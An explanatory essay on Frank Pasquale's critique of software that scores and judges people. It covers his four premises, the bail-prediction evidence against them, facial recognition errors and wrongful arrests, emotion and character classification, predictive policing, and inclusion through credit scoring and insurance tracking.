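# Frank Pasquale on facial recognition, social credit and machines judging humans

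## Why Pasquale treats the judging of people as a special danger

Frank Pasquale is an American legal scholar who writes about algorithms, artificial intelligence and the institutions that use them. According to the law blog AUSPUBLAW, he is Professor of Law at Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School; he previously taught at Seton Hall, Maryland and Brooklyn. His two best-known books are *The Black Box Society* (2015) and *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). The first is about the secret algorithms behind reputation, search and finance. In CLJPP's interview *The Black Box Society*, he said the book's subjects include "runaway data", which is used in one context and then turns up, unfairly, in another. *New Laws of Robotics* ranges more widely, covering medicine, teaching, the media, war and work.

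The fifth chapter of that second book, "Machines Judging Humans", is about using software to score, rank, classify or predict people in order to decide how to treat them. Pasquale thinks this practice has dangers that better software will not remove. He applies this argument to face-reading systems, policing tools, credit scores and China's social credit system, and he wants the law to ban some uses, pause others and license the rest.

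The book's title plays on the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote for robots in 1942. Pasquale addresses his four to the people who build the machines. As Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, states them, they come to this:

1. Robots and AI should complement professionals and not replace them.
2. They should not counterfeit humanity.
3. They should not intensify zero-sum arms races.
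4. They must always indicate who created, controls and owns them.

Pasquale discusses the judging of people under the third law. He warns that tools pioneered by armies can spread to the police and civil government, and that they become oppressive once they are "ranking and rating everyone at all times". In *A World Ruled by Persons, Not Machines*, a review of the book, the economist Raphaele Chappe finds a second arms race in this ranking, among individuals who release more and more personal data to get a good rating. Pasquale placed the chapter on judging people between one on automated media and one on autonomous forces.

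Pasquale does not oppose automation in general. In *New Laws of Robotics*, slides for a book talk at Academia Sinica, Pasquale (2020) listed manufacturing, logistics, transport, mining and agriculture as fields to automate fast. He also included medical testing, with a qualification. In most of these fields, the machine works on things rather than people.

### Mending and ending

Pasquale's 2019 essay *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, published on the LPE Project's blog on law and political economy, places his argument within a wider movement. Algorithmic accountability is the effort by researchers, campaigners and regulators to make the owners of consequential software answer for what it does. Pasquale says the first wave improves existing systems. Researchers find that a hiring tool or a lending model treats one group worse than another and press for audits, better data and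 lower error rates. Some of this pressure works. For example, the Australian government reversed parts of "robodebt", its automated pursuit of alleged debts.

Second-wave critics ask whether anyone should use such systems at all and, if so, who gets to govern them. In Pasquale's example of a mental health app, a first-wave critic checks whether the app's language data cover enough accents and ways of speaking, while a second-wave critic asks whether the app will replace trained therapists with something cheaper and more limited. The debates on face software and lending divide in the same way.

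Pasquale thinks the two camps help each other for now, because critics who slow a system's deployment give reformers time to repair it. But he foresees a quarrel between people who want to fix the scoring and ranking of persons by computer and people who are "at least open to ending or limiting" it. That wording is cautious, as is the subtitle of his Oxford lecture two years later, "The Promise and Perils of Formalizing Evaluative Criteria" (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Ethics in AI Colloquium with Frank Pasquale*, 2021). Formalising evaluative criteria means turning the standards by which someone judges a person into rules or numbers that software can apply. Pasquale grants that this has promise, but his argument is about the perils.

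### The argument, step by step

That argument runs through several of his papers as well as the book. Set out in order, it has four premises:

1. In human affairs, people disagree about what counts as success.
2. Software needs a fixed target, so formalising the criteria hands the choice of target to whoever writes the metric.
3. The person under judgment loses reasons, a hearing and an accountable judge.
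4. People reshape themselves to suit the measure.

Pasquale concludes that accuracy alone cannot justify using machines to evaluate people, and that institutions should forgo some uses however accurate the software becomes. Two of the papers are mostly about whether software can replace doctors, teachers and lawyers, so their reasoning needs some adapting before it applies to scoring people. In an invented example, a nurse named Ana applies for a job with a hospital group. Its software ranks applicants by how closely they resemble past recruits who stayed at least a year, and it puts her near the bottom. She left her last job after eight months to look after her father.

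People can disagree about what makes a good nurse. A hospital group's finance office may want nurses who stay, patients may prefer nurses who listen, and a ward manager may want nurses who speak up when a doctor gets a dose wrong. In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Pasquale blames two habits of thought for hiding such disagreements. Reductionism breaks professions into jobs, jobs into tasks, and tasks into observation, information processing and action. Functionalism treats each part of society as an organ that serves the whole body, so that schools exist to supply workers and clinics exist to keep them productive. He argues that this comparison fits society poorly because an organism's parts work together to keep it in balance, while people have many goals and satisfying some of them frustrates others.

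Pasquale concedes that software can cool a server farm better than any engineer, a task with many variables but a clear goal. He contrasts this with the choice facing a patient with late-stage heart failure, who will probably die within three months without heart surgery and has a one in ten chance of surviving another eleven months with it. Pasquale writes that at somewhat worse odds he would never have the surgery, but other patients might. More data would not settle which choice is right. The book makes the same point about professional work in general, where the definition of success is "highly contestable", a 

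phrase Chad Squitieri quotes from it in his review, *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*. In *The Perils of Objectivity*, Peng and Simard-Halm raise a similar objection to risk scores in criminal courts, where people disagree on both ethical and practical grounds about which outcomes to want.

Somebody decided that a good nurse is one who stays twelve months, perhaps only because payroll records showed how long nurses stayed. On Squitieri's reading, Pasquale fears that roboticists and computer scientists will define success by their own biases and motives, far from the people affected. Squitieri uses an example from another of Pasquale's papers. Poorer patients do worse after organ transplants, possibly because of difficulties that come with low income, and a model trained on those outcomes may recommend against treating them.

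Pasquale gives a subtler example from hospital rankings. Latino patients in the American Southwest seem to live longer than their blood pressure and weight would suggest. Should a hospital that treats many of them be ranked lower because its good results are partly due to its patients? He calls such questions political and philosophical, and it is hard to see how a statistician could answer them from the data.

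The premise holds mainly because of scale. If one vendor supplies a hundred hospitals, its definition of a good nurse applies to Ana at all of them, whereas a hundred managers would have differed. The book calls this uniformity "mental monoculture", a term Squitieri quotes. A manager with a private notion of the good nurse also picks a target, though, and nobody can inspect hers, while an employer could publish a metric and let people argue with it.

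**Reasons, a hearing and someone to answer**

Ana has a good explanation for her eight months, but the form has no box for it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a worse case. A system for allocating home care asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered none because the applicant was an amputee.

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) argues that due process depends on explanations that people can follow as a narrative, and that a responsible person has to give them in language. He draws on what the legal scholar Richard Fallon calls the Legal Process conception of the rule of law, which requires officials to connect existing law to the particular case by reasoned argument, subject to review by a court. Most living law, Pasquale says, falls somewhere between rules precise enough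 for a computer to apply and unlimited discretion. American officials once adopted a "grid" of preset factors for disability claims, but discretion soon returned because sick and disabled people did not fit its categories.

People still decide when a process is automated, but responsibility moves to the programmers, whom the claimant never meets. In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Pasquale adds that managers and bureaucrats should not hide behind algorithms.

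This premise is strongest against the state, because people often have no other decision-maker to turn to. It has less force against companies. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* concedes that the law often leaves them free to decide on poor grounds or none. A human recruiter might have sent Ana a form letter. The missing box is also a weaker complaint than it was in 2019, since a language model can now read her covering letter and write her a paragraph of reasons. But Pasquale asks for a person who takes responsibility for those reasons and can change the decision, and a fluent paragraph is no evidence that such a person exists.

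People change their behavior to suit the measure used to judge them. If nurses learn that leaving a job within twelve months counts against them, they may stay in bad posts or leave short ones off their applications. Pasquale cites Campbell's Law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, which says that the more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more it corrupts the activity it is meant to monitor. Surgeons rated on thirty-day mortality may avoid the sickest patients. Schools under pressure from test scores drop art and physical education. In the book, according to Squitieri, Pasquale also worries that pupils who are constantly recorded in class may stop asking questions for fear that the software will mark them as problem children.

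Employers can fight gaming by keeping the formula secret, and some buy secret rankings of their staff for this purpose. Rutgers University's graduate faculty voted 114 to 2 to condemn that practice. Two of Pasquale's premises create a dilemma here, because publishing a metric invites gaming, but an institution that keeps it secret cannot give reasons. Software makes the pressure to game a measure more constant, but that pressure is much older than software. People also coach themselves for interviews, and Campbell was writing about statistics in general.

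### A judge who could be judged

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that software should not judge people even if programmers make it accurate, fair and articulate. Pasquale enthusiastically reviewed their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, in 2019 for Jotwell, an online journal in which scholars recommend each other's work.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue for role-reversibility, the principle that "[t]hose who exercise judgment should be vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects." In a democracy, citizens impose the rules on themselves, so the judge and the defendant should each be able to say truthfully that they could have been in the other's place. This cannot be true of a machine, because it cannot go to prison in any sense that matters to it. They defend the jury on the same ground. Jurors may be no wiser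 than officials, but they approach judging as people who could have been the defendant.

The argument does not depend on accuracy. Its proponents insist that reversibility has value even if it improves no decision, and they ask what should happen once the practical objections to AI judges no longer apply. Pasquale connects the idea to hearings. He argues that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what a prison term or a lost benefit means. He adds that authoritarian legal systems, which place officials above the people they judge, are among the most enthusiastic about automatic verdicts.

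Much ordinary judging may not meet this standard. A well-paid judge who rules on evictions will probably never face one. The principle also offers little guidance on private decisions, although the manager who turned Ana down was presumably once an applicant too. It fits the criminal court best, where it provides a reason for having a human judge that no benchmark can refute. That reason may still not justify a large loss of accuracy.

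### The case for the algorithm

The comparison so far has been too generous to humans. Real judges are tired, partial and inconsistent, and they jail people by mistake. Daniel Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), call the defence of software on these grounds the Awful Human Argument. Cass Sunstein, one of its advocates, holds that algorithms can remove "noise", the unwanted variation between judgments, and counteract the biases that come from mental shortcuts.

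Some of the evidence comes from Pasquale's own papers. He cites research in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a prominent college football team lost unexpectedly. In the paper on professional judgment, he discusses a list of examples from Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, two MIT researchers who favour data over expert intuition. In one, a model with six variables forecast the US Supreme Court's rulings in its 2002 term better than 83 legal experts did. In another, a nonverbal IQ test brought more minority children into one county's gifted programme than nominations by parents and teachers had.

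The best-known study of judges, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, concerns bail. The team used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested by New York City police between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on charges, criminal records and age to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that state law told judges to weigh at the time. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if free, so the team relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some much more lenient than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to pick more of them to detain, and compared the result with the record of stricter judges.

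Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. In a policy simulation, following the model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent without more failures to appear. Either gain could have been achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

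Those numbers describe what would happen if courts obeyed the model, but later work looked at courts that only consult one. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied Kentucky after a 2011 law made risk scores a mandatory part of the bail decision. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined judges who could override a score. When they did, about 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better.

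In one reply, Pasquale correctly points out that data and algorithms come from experienced and expert humans. That doesn't answer this evidence, because a model that learns from human records can still predict better than the humans who made them.

Pasquale gives a better answer in *A Rule of Persons*, which discusses a finding that judges granted more parole requests after lunch than before it. (Other researchers attribute part of that pattern to the order of the cases.) He wants such a result to prompt judges to guard against the bias or, failing that, "to snack regularly". He thinks software should serve as an alarm, as it does for pharmacists, and leave the decision to a person. He also points out that lawyers could misuse such findings, for instance by sending tall advocates before judges who favour tall people.

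Solove and Matsumi attack the comparison itself. An algorithm can forecast reoffending, but how much the forecast should count in a sentence depends on one's theory of punishment, which no data set contains. Reoffending also depends partly on the sentence, through what happens in prison and after release, so using a forecast in sentencing helps change the outcome it predicts. They add that human inconsistency can soften bias, because a prejudiced official handles only some cases, while software is applied to all of them. This last point is weaker than the others, because inconsistent prejudice still harms the people it affects, and an auditor can at least find and correct a bias that operates the same way every time.

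*When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the best answer to the objection that humans are black boxes too. Hiring, credit and admissions decisions rarely rest on one person's private judgment. Bureaucracies make them, and they require staff to follow rules, give reasons and allow appeals because individual judgment is unreliable. Human failings are therefore a reason to keep those protections when bureaucracies start using software.

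However, Solove and Matsumi are just as sceptical of the claim that people and machines decide best together, which they call the Better Together Argument and which is close to Pasquale's first law. People defer to automated advice, miss its errors and depart from it in ways that reduce accuracy. In one experiment they cite, the warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires alongside COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score, had no significant effect on participants' decisions. Together with the findings on overrides, this suggests that putting a person in charge of a score may sacrifice much of its accuracy while adding little human judgment.

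Of the four premises, the one about disagreement over success holds up best. The bail study does little to weaken it, because a statute had already set the outcome to predict, and Kleinberg and colleagues themselves worried that judges might care about things their model left out. In sentencing or hiring, where nobody has settled the target, the premise applies fully. The worry about who writes the metric is serious when a private vendor's hidden definition spreads across a whole field, but much less so when a legislature sets the target in public. An agency can keep reasons, hearings and a responsible official alongside a score if it pays for them, so automation is likely to remove them but doesn't have to. People do change their behavior to suit measures, whether or not software is involved.

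None of the four premises implies that human judges predict better than machines, and on bail they evidently predict worse. Anyone who prefers human judges there because they can give reasons or because their decisions can be reversed has to accept that some defendants who would have come to court will be held in jail.

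## Facial recognition, face classification and policing algorithms

A bail score requires a person's record, but face software needs only a picture, which a camera can take from across the street without the person noticing. Facial recognition matches a face to a known identity, while face classification infers a trait, an emotion or a tendency from a face without identifying the person. Pasquale objects to both, though some of his arguments apply to only one.

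### How the software works

Suppose a shop's camera films a thief, and a detective runs a still from the film through a police database. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, describes the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. A neural network turns the face in the still into a template, a list of numbers. In training, engineers adjusted the network until two pictures of one person gave similar numbers and pictures of different people did not.
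2. The software compares the template with those in a gallery, which may hold mugshots, driving-licence photographs or pictures from the internet. Each comparison gives a similarity score.
3. The software returns every face that scores above a threshold, or else a list of the faces that score highest.
4. Someone looks at these candidates and decides whether one of them is the thief.

Searching a police gallery may take millions of comparisons, each with a chance of a false match, whereas unlocking a phone takes only one, with the owner's face.

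Every step can go wrong. A blurred or badly lit still can cause the software to miss a true match, and two people who look alike can produce a false match even in perfect photographs. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with mugshots, the software returned matches for 28 of them. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent and that police should use 99 percent. Neither percentage is the probability that a match is correct. In *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face algorithms, warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities.

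NIST considers ranked lists without a threshold suitable for police investigations because people then judge the candidates. But such a list has somebody at the top even if the thief is not in the gallery. The reviewer then has to tell the thief apart from a stranger whom the software picked for looking like him, and people are often worse at this than the software.

*Facial Recognition Technology*, by Selwyn, Andrejevic and colleagues, separates systems that establish who someone is from systems that infer what someone is like or how they feel. The second kind, face classification, uses no gallery or identities. A developer collects photographs with labels such as "happy" or "convicted", trains a network to predict the labels, and runs it on new faces. The labels can introduce errors. A "happy" label may record only what an annotator thought of a smile, and a "convicted" label leaves out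 offenders the police never caught.

Pasquale's premise that people disagree about what counts as success is a weak argument against face matching, because there is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person. It is a far stronger argument against much of face classification, because questions such as whether a pupil is "engaged" often have no correct answer, or at least none that everybody would accept.

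### Two objections to recognition

In his LPE Project essay, Pasquale first objects that many facial recognition systems do badly on minorities' faces, a problem researchers have tried to fix by raising the success rate for minorities to that of the majority. His other objection is that police and governments may use the systems for oppression or social sorting, in which case recognizing minorities more accurately would harm them more. He writes that people who take this view will resist adding minority faces to databases as "yet another form of predatory inclusion", a term he also applies to harmful lending.

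Chen (2021), in *Pasquale Chapters 5-6*, a set of slides on the book, finds both objections there under the heading of misrecognition. The term covers false matches and failures to identify minorities, but also the loss of anonymity in a crowd when the software identifies people correctly. Pasquale gives an extreme example in his article on the new laws, where face databases combined with cheap micro-drones would make an anonymous assassination force of "unprecedented precision and lethality".

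Pasquale's phrase "adding faces to a database" can mean adding them to the training data or to the gallery that police search. Adding minority faces to the training data can teach a network to tell members of a group apart, which reduces false matches. Adding them to the gallery exposes more people to police searches and, as NIST points out, gives the software more chances to make a false match within that group. The charge of predatory inclusion is strongest against larger galleries. Better training data does not put anyone in a police database, but it makes the tool more useful to its owner.

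### The evidence on error

The best-known study of bias in face software is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. According to Lin's *How to Save Face & the Fourth Amendment* (2023), they found that commercial programs misclassified darker-skinned women nearly 35 percent of the time and lighter-skinned men about 1 percent of the time. Writers on facial recognition often cite these figures, but the programs classified faces by gender rather than identifying people.

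NIST's tests of matching itself show rapid progress. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm in March 2026 missed about one true match in 500 when comparing mugshots, at a threshold that let through one false match in a million comparisons. But when images from a kiosk camera were compared with visa photographs, a leading system missed about one true match in 30. Surveillance stills are even harder to match, and nobody has a large collection of them with known identities to measure the errors.

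The gaps between groups are widest for false matches. Among the ten best systems in NIST's March 2025 results, the false-match rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. For the top system, the rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Such an extreme comparison is unreliable because the samples are small. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, says the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. The direction of the gap is well established, but its size depends heavily on the test.

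NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists having too few training pictures of a group as one possible cause of extra false matches. Missed matches depend more on photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin, and differ less between groups. Since 2018, the gaps between groups have narrowed for some vendors and grown for others, which suggests that the problem is partly fixable.

### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* gives a higher count. Both counts are probably too low, because suspects may never learn that a face search led police to them. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood. Police held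 Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. Randal Reid spent nearly a week in jail, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay him $200,000.

Robert Dillon's case shows how the steps combine. In August 2024, police arrested Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home in Fort Myers, Florida. ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* gives his side, as the ACLU is representing him in a lawsuit filed in June 2026. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy stills through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and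 police got a warrant on that basis. According to the ACLU of Florida, police left out of the warrant application that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant and that licence-plate readers had not recorded Dillon's car nearby.

The line-up was weak evidence. The software had chosen Dillon because he looked like the man on film, so a witness who remembered that man might well choose Dillon too. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives the software's score as 93 percent, which sounds more impressive than it is because, according to NIST, such a score is not a probability.

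The Florida system runs algorithms from Idemia. Two months after Dillon sued, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest identification test. Police may have used an older version in 2024, but a good benchmark result would not have led anyone to check where Dillon had been. The Jacksonville sheriff's office, which had run the search for Dillon, also jailed Jalil Richardson for more than 50 days over a stolen vehicle. Common Dreams reports that his time sheets showed he had been at work in North Carolina. The office replied that facial recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox". Police should use it that way, but in these cases they hardly used the other tools.

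### A crowd, with and without errors

Scanning a crowd multiplies even rare errors. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Police scan 100,000 people entering a stadium against a watchlist of 1,000, and 20 people on the list are in the crowd. The software makes only one false match per million comparisons. But it compares every visitor with 1,000 faces, so an innocent visitor has about a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alert:

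- False alerts: about 100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100
- True alerts, if the software catches 90 percent of the people on the list: 20 × 0.9 = 18

About 85 percent of the alerts point to the wrong person. If a fifth of the visitors belong to a group whose false-match rate is five times as high, that group sets off about 100 false alerts and everyone else about 80. The number of false alerts depends partly on the system's settings. With a stricter threshold that produces one false match per hundred million comparisons, police could expect about one false alert in the original crowd, though they would miss more of the people they were looking for.

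If the software made no errors, it would pick out all 20 people and nobody else, and the objection from unequal error would disappear. It would still check nearly 100,000 people whom nobody suspected of anything, and whether that was acceptable would depend on who wrote the list. Few visitors would complain if the 20 were wanted for murder, but if the event were a protest and the 20 were its organisers, a perfect system would be worse than a poor one, which would miss some of them. Selwyn and colleagues report that authorities in Myanmar and Russia have used the technology against protesters, and that Chinese authorities have used it to suppress the Uyghurs.

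This objection concerns the people who hold the technology, so no benchmark result can settle it. For the same reason, it is a weak objection to a phone that recognises its owner. Its strength also depends on the country, the courts and the rules for watchlists.

### What the police gain

Police have had successes with facial recognition. The Federation of American Scientists reports that it led to 2,878 arrests in the New York Police Department's first five years of using it, and that London's Metropolitan Police made 100 arrests with mounted cameras, including that of a kidnapping suspect. Police in New Delhi used the software to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In 2023 the FBI and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children identified or arrested 68 trafficking suspects.

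These figures show that the software produces leads, but not how many of the arrests led to convictions or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. The cases of missing children are the hardest for a critic to dismiss, because the child the police identify is the one who benefits.

Pasquale leaves room for gains of this kind in his essays but does not weigh them against the harms. In the LPE Project essay, he presents licensing for "socially productive uses" as an alternative to a ban, and in Brooklyn Law Notes he accepts that some surveillance is valuable, such as contact tracing during an epidemic. He could consistently allow a search for a lost child and oppose the routine scanning of crowds, but both can run on the same cameras and software, with only the list of faces to look for changed.

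### Reading character from a face

Researchers have claimed that software can read sexual orientation and intelligence from faces, and one start-up has claimed to spot paedophiles and terrorists. In *When Machine Learning Is Facially Invalid*, a column in a computing magazine, Pasquale (2018) first questions the data behind such claims. One study compared prisoners' faces with other people's, but time in prison may itself have aged the prisoners, changed their expressions or left them with broken noses. The prisoners also represented only the offenders whom police caught. The software that seemed to detect gay faces used pictures from dating sites, so it may have learned how gay and straight people of one period presented themselves there, for example by wearing glasses or facial hair. One study of orientation used only white faces.

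Better data could answer all of these criticisms, but Pasquale writes that even if such a system were "by some miracle 100% accurate", its methods would not be consistent with the rule of law. He relies on Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who co-wrote the paper on role-reversible judgment and argues that police must give a plausible account of why they suspect someone, and that a statistical account is not enough. Pasquale makes the same argument in the chapter on judging people, where he says we need to know both that the state is watching us and why.

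This argument is stronger against face classification than against facial recognition. Telling Richardson that he looks like the man on a film gives him a reason he could answer with time sheets, whereas telling someone that their face resembles the faces of criminals gives them nothing to answer.

Pasquale also sees a double bind. If nobody can show that the shape of a face affects crime, policing by face is arbitrary and burdens people for something they mostly cannot control. If somebody could show it, the state could tell people how to change their faces, an extraordinarily intimate form of control. He concludes that some research programmes are best not pursued and that this "might be one of them". A year later, in the LPE Project essay, he added mortality risk to the things that promoters say software can read from a face, and asked whether anyone should do such research at all.

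Others share his view of the science. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a 2024 paper quoted in the blog post *Machine learning has a pseudoscience problem* (2025), treats the revival of physiognomy, the reading of character from faces, as a case study in the misuse of machine learning. Stopping the research has a drawback, though, because companies may keep selling such products, and somebody has to test their claims to refute them. Predicting mortality risk also seems different from predicting criminality, because death is a definite outcome and a doctor who spotted an early sign of illness in a patient's face could help. The danger is that an insurer or employer could get the same estimate, which the column's argument about police suspicion does not cover.

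### Emotions at school and at work

Emotion recognition is the type of face classification people are most likely to meet in daily life. *Humans First*, Drone Wars' review of *New Laws of Robotics*, describes one of the book's examples, the Class Care System from the Chinese company Hanwang. The system's cameras identify each pupil and classify behaviour as, for example, "focused", "distracted" or "sleeping". In Boston Review (2018), Pasquale described another experimental system that scans a classroom every thirty seconds and records each pupil as happy, angry, fearful, confused or upset. He feared that such a system could go on to prescribe the right expression, which would give pupils another reason to hide confusion from the camera.

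Employers are interested too. In one scenario in Chen's slides, a chief executive gives a presentation to staff around the world while software picks out those who are not engaged. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes how the company Zenus trained its system on facial expressions labelled with feelings. Zenus checked the results partly by asking people how they had felt when the camera took their picture. That is a better check than an annotator's guess, but it shows only that the system works on people who had no reason to hide anything.

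In *More Than a Feeling*, an essay for Real Life, Pasquale criticises the science behind emotion recognition software. He cites psychologists who found that people do not reliably express the same emotion with the same facial movements. He also cites the researcher Lauren Rhue, who found that software assigned threatening emotions to Black men more often than to white men, even when they were smiling. But he doubts that anyone should try to fix the technology. An anger score enters a database and affects decisions whether or not the person was angry, and people learn to perform for the camera. In his example, people become very deferential to the police after a series of well-publicised killings. Software learns to treat that deference as normal and gives suspects "obedience scores", which put anyone who fails to perform it at greater risk of violence.

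Pasquale admits that people already adjust their expressions for each other, but argues that software draws cruder conclusions and applies them to far more people. This argument is persuasive for hiring, schools and the police, but less so for the drowsiness alerts in some cars. Those alerts also infer a state from a face, but sleepiness is fairly easy to define and the warning serves the driver.

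### Predicting where crime will happen

Predictive policing has a similar problem with its data. The software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and commanders send patrols there. In the 2018 column, Pasquale argues that the records reflect old decisions to concentrate police in minority neighbourhoods, and that officers find more crime wherever there are more officers. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. Police have always sent twice as many patrols to the first, so they record 30 offences there and 15 in the second. The software estimates that the first district has twice as much crime and recommends sending it twice as many patrols. The next month's records seem to confirm the forecast, although both districts have the same number of offences.

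The loop is strongest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession. It is weaker for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report wherever the patrols are.

Field evaluations of predictive policing have had mixed results. In Los Angeles, George Mohler and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, found that patrols following an algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols following human analysts' forecasts had no significant effect. Some of the team had helped to found PredPol, which sold such software. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood (2014), in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, found no significant fall in property crime in a Louisiana trial. The same three researchers studied a Chicago list of people at high risk of gun violence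 in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and Mohler's later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), examined arrests from the same Los Angeles experiments and found no significant difference in their racial make-up between algorithmic and ordinary patrols. The software apparently did not add to whatever bias there was. Because the study used ordinary patrols as its baseline, this finding is compatible with Pasquale's charge that the software launders existing bias into scores that look objective.

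In slides on the chapter, Chen describes automated enforcement as cheap and efficient, but warns that effective robotic policing would make it easier for governments to abuse their power. This applies the earlier objection from accuracy to patrols and punishment.

Pasquale wrote about police data well before he wrote about facial analysis. Citron and Pasquale (2011), in *Network Accountability for the Domestic Intelligence Apparatus*, examined fusion centers, the offices where American federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. They argued that the law holds agencies to account one at a time, which fails when many agencies act together. They wanted technical standards that would let reviewers trace exchanges of data, and legal means for people to get errors corrected quickly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, later counted 80 fusion centers and found that they had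 expanded from counterterrorism to all kinds of crimes and hazards. It also found that the Department of Homeland Security, which helps fund the centers, had failed to ensure they used its resources properly. Dillon's case shows that the problem of agencies acting together also arises with face searches. One sheriff's office ran the search on a system operated by another, and a third agency obtained the warrant. He is suing all three.

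## From credit scores to China's social credit system

Lenders and insurers gather records about almost everybody, not just the suspects whose records fusion centers pool. In *Humans Judged by Machines*, Pasquale (2021) discusses companies that use new data and software for old financial business, such as deciding who gets a loan. They usually defend this on grounds of financial inclusion, since a lender that knows more about its applicants can lend to people whom banks turn away for lack of a credit history. Pasquale accepts that some people will get credit this way, but he objects to the terms. He names three kinds of inclusion that he thinks lawmakers should discourage or ban.

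### Three kinds of harmful inclusion

Predatory inclusion harms borrowers more than it helps them. Pasquale's example is for-profit colleges that persuade people desperate for better work to borrow heavily for courses of doubtful value.

Creepy inclusion gives a company an intimate view of someone's life. Pasquale imagines a parent in December who keeps sorting toys by price and walks from shop to shop without buying anything. A lender that tracked the parent's phone could wait for the hour when despair was most likely and then show the message "Let our credit save your Christmas!" He also counts cheaper credit in exchange for constant phone tracking as creepy inclusion. He points out that an employee might get a restraining order against a boss who asked to follow her around all day, yet a tracker on her phone seems less of a threat.

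Subordinating inclusion rewards submission. Pasquale cites an Indian lending app that lowers the scores of people who engage in political activity. He expects lenders to discover that people who sue their landlords or file grievances at work are more likely to dispute charges, or even to default. Even if that correlation is real, he would keep it out of credit decisions, because borrowers would otherwise compete to show that they will "accept any indignity in order to get ahead".

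More accurate software could reduce predatory lending, at least by lenders who lose money when a borrower defaults. It would not protect the parent in the toy shop, because a lender with a better model would time the advert more effectively.

### Why refusing does not help

People can refuse to be tracked, but refusing increasingly puts them at a disadvantage. The car insurer Progressive offers discounts to drivers who install a device that records hard braking, and John Hancock sells life insurance to people who wear fitness trackers. Pasquale argues that once enough customers agree to tracking, anyone who refuses looks suspicious.

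In a hypothetical example, ten drivers cost an insurer $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 a year. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $550. Then it offers a tracker, and anyone who accepts pays only what he or she costs the insurer.

1. The five cheapest drivers accept, because they save money.
2. The other five cost $800 on average, so the insurer raises their price to $800. The $600 and $700 drivers now accept.
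3. The last three cost $900 on average. The $800 driver accepts, the price rises to $950, and the $900 driver accepts too.

Only the worst driver still refuses a tracker, and the insurer can work out why. It still collects $5,500 in total. Pasquale warns that a race like this can end in an equilibrium "which benefits no one". That goes too far here, because the five drivers who are cheapest to insure pay less, and some people may drive better when an insurer is watching. But nine drivers have given up their privacy, and four of them pay more than they did before the trackers.

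Other signals are impossible to withhold. Pasquale describes a study of people who had searched Bing extensively for Parkinson's disease, a group far more likely than the general population to have it. Software found tremors in their mouse movements that differed from other users' by microseconds, too little for a person to notice. The searches were only a stand-in for a diagnosis, so a lender using this signal would misjudge some people. Even so, a woman who does not know that her hand trembles cannot hide the tremor or decide whether to disclose it, and no privacy software would help her. Pasquale concludes that the law has to control who uses such a finding, which her doctor may need but her bank and employer do not.

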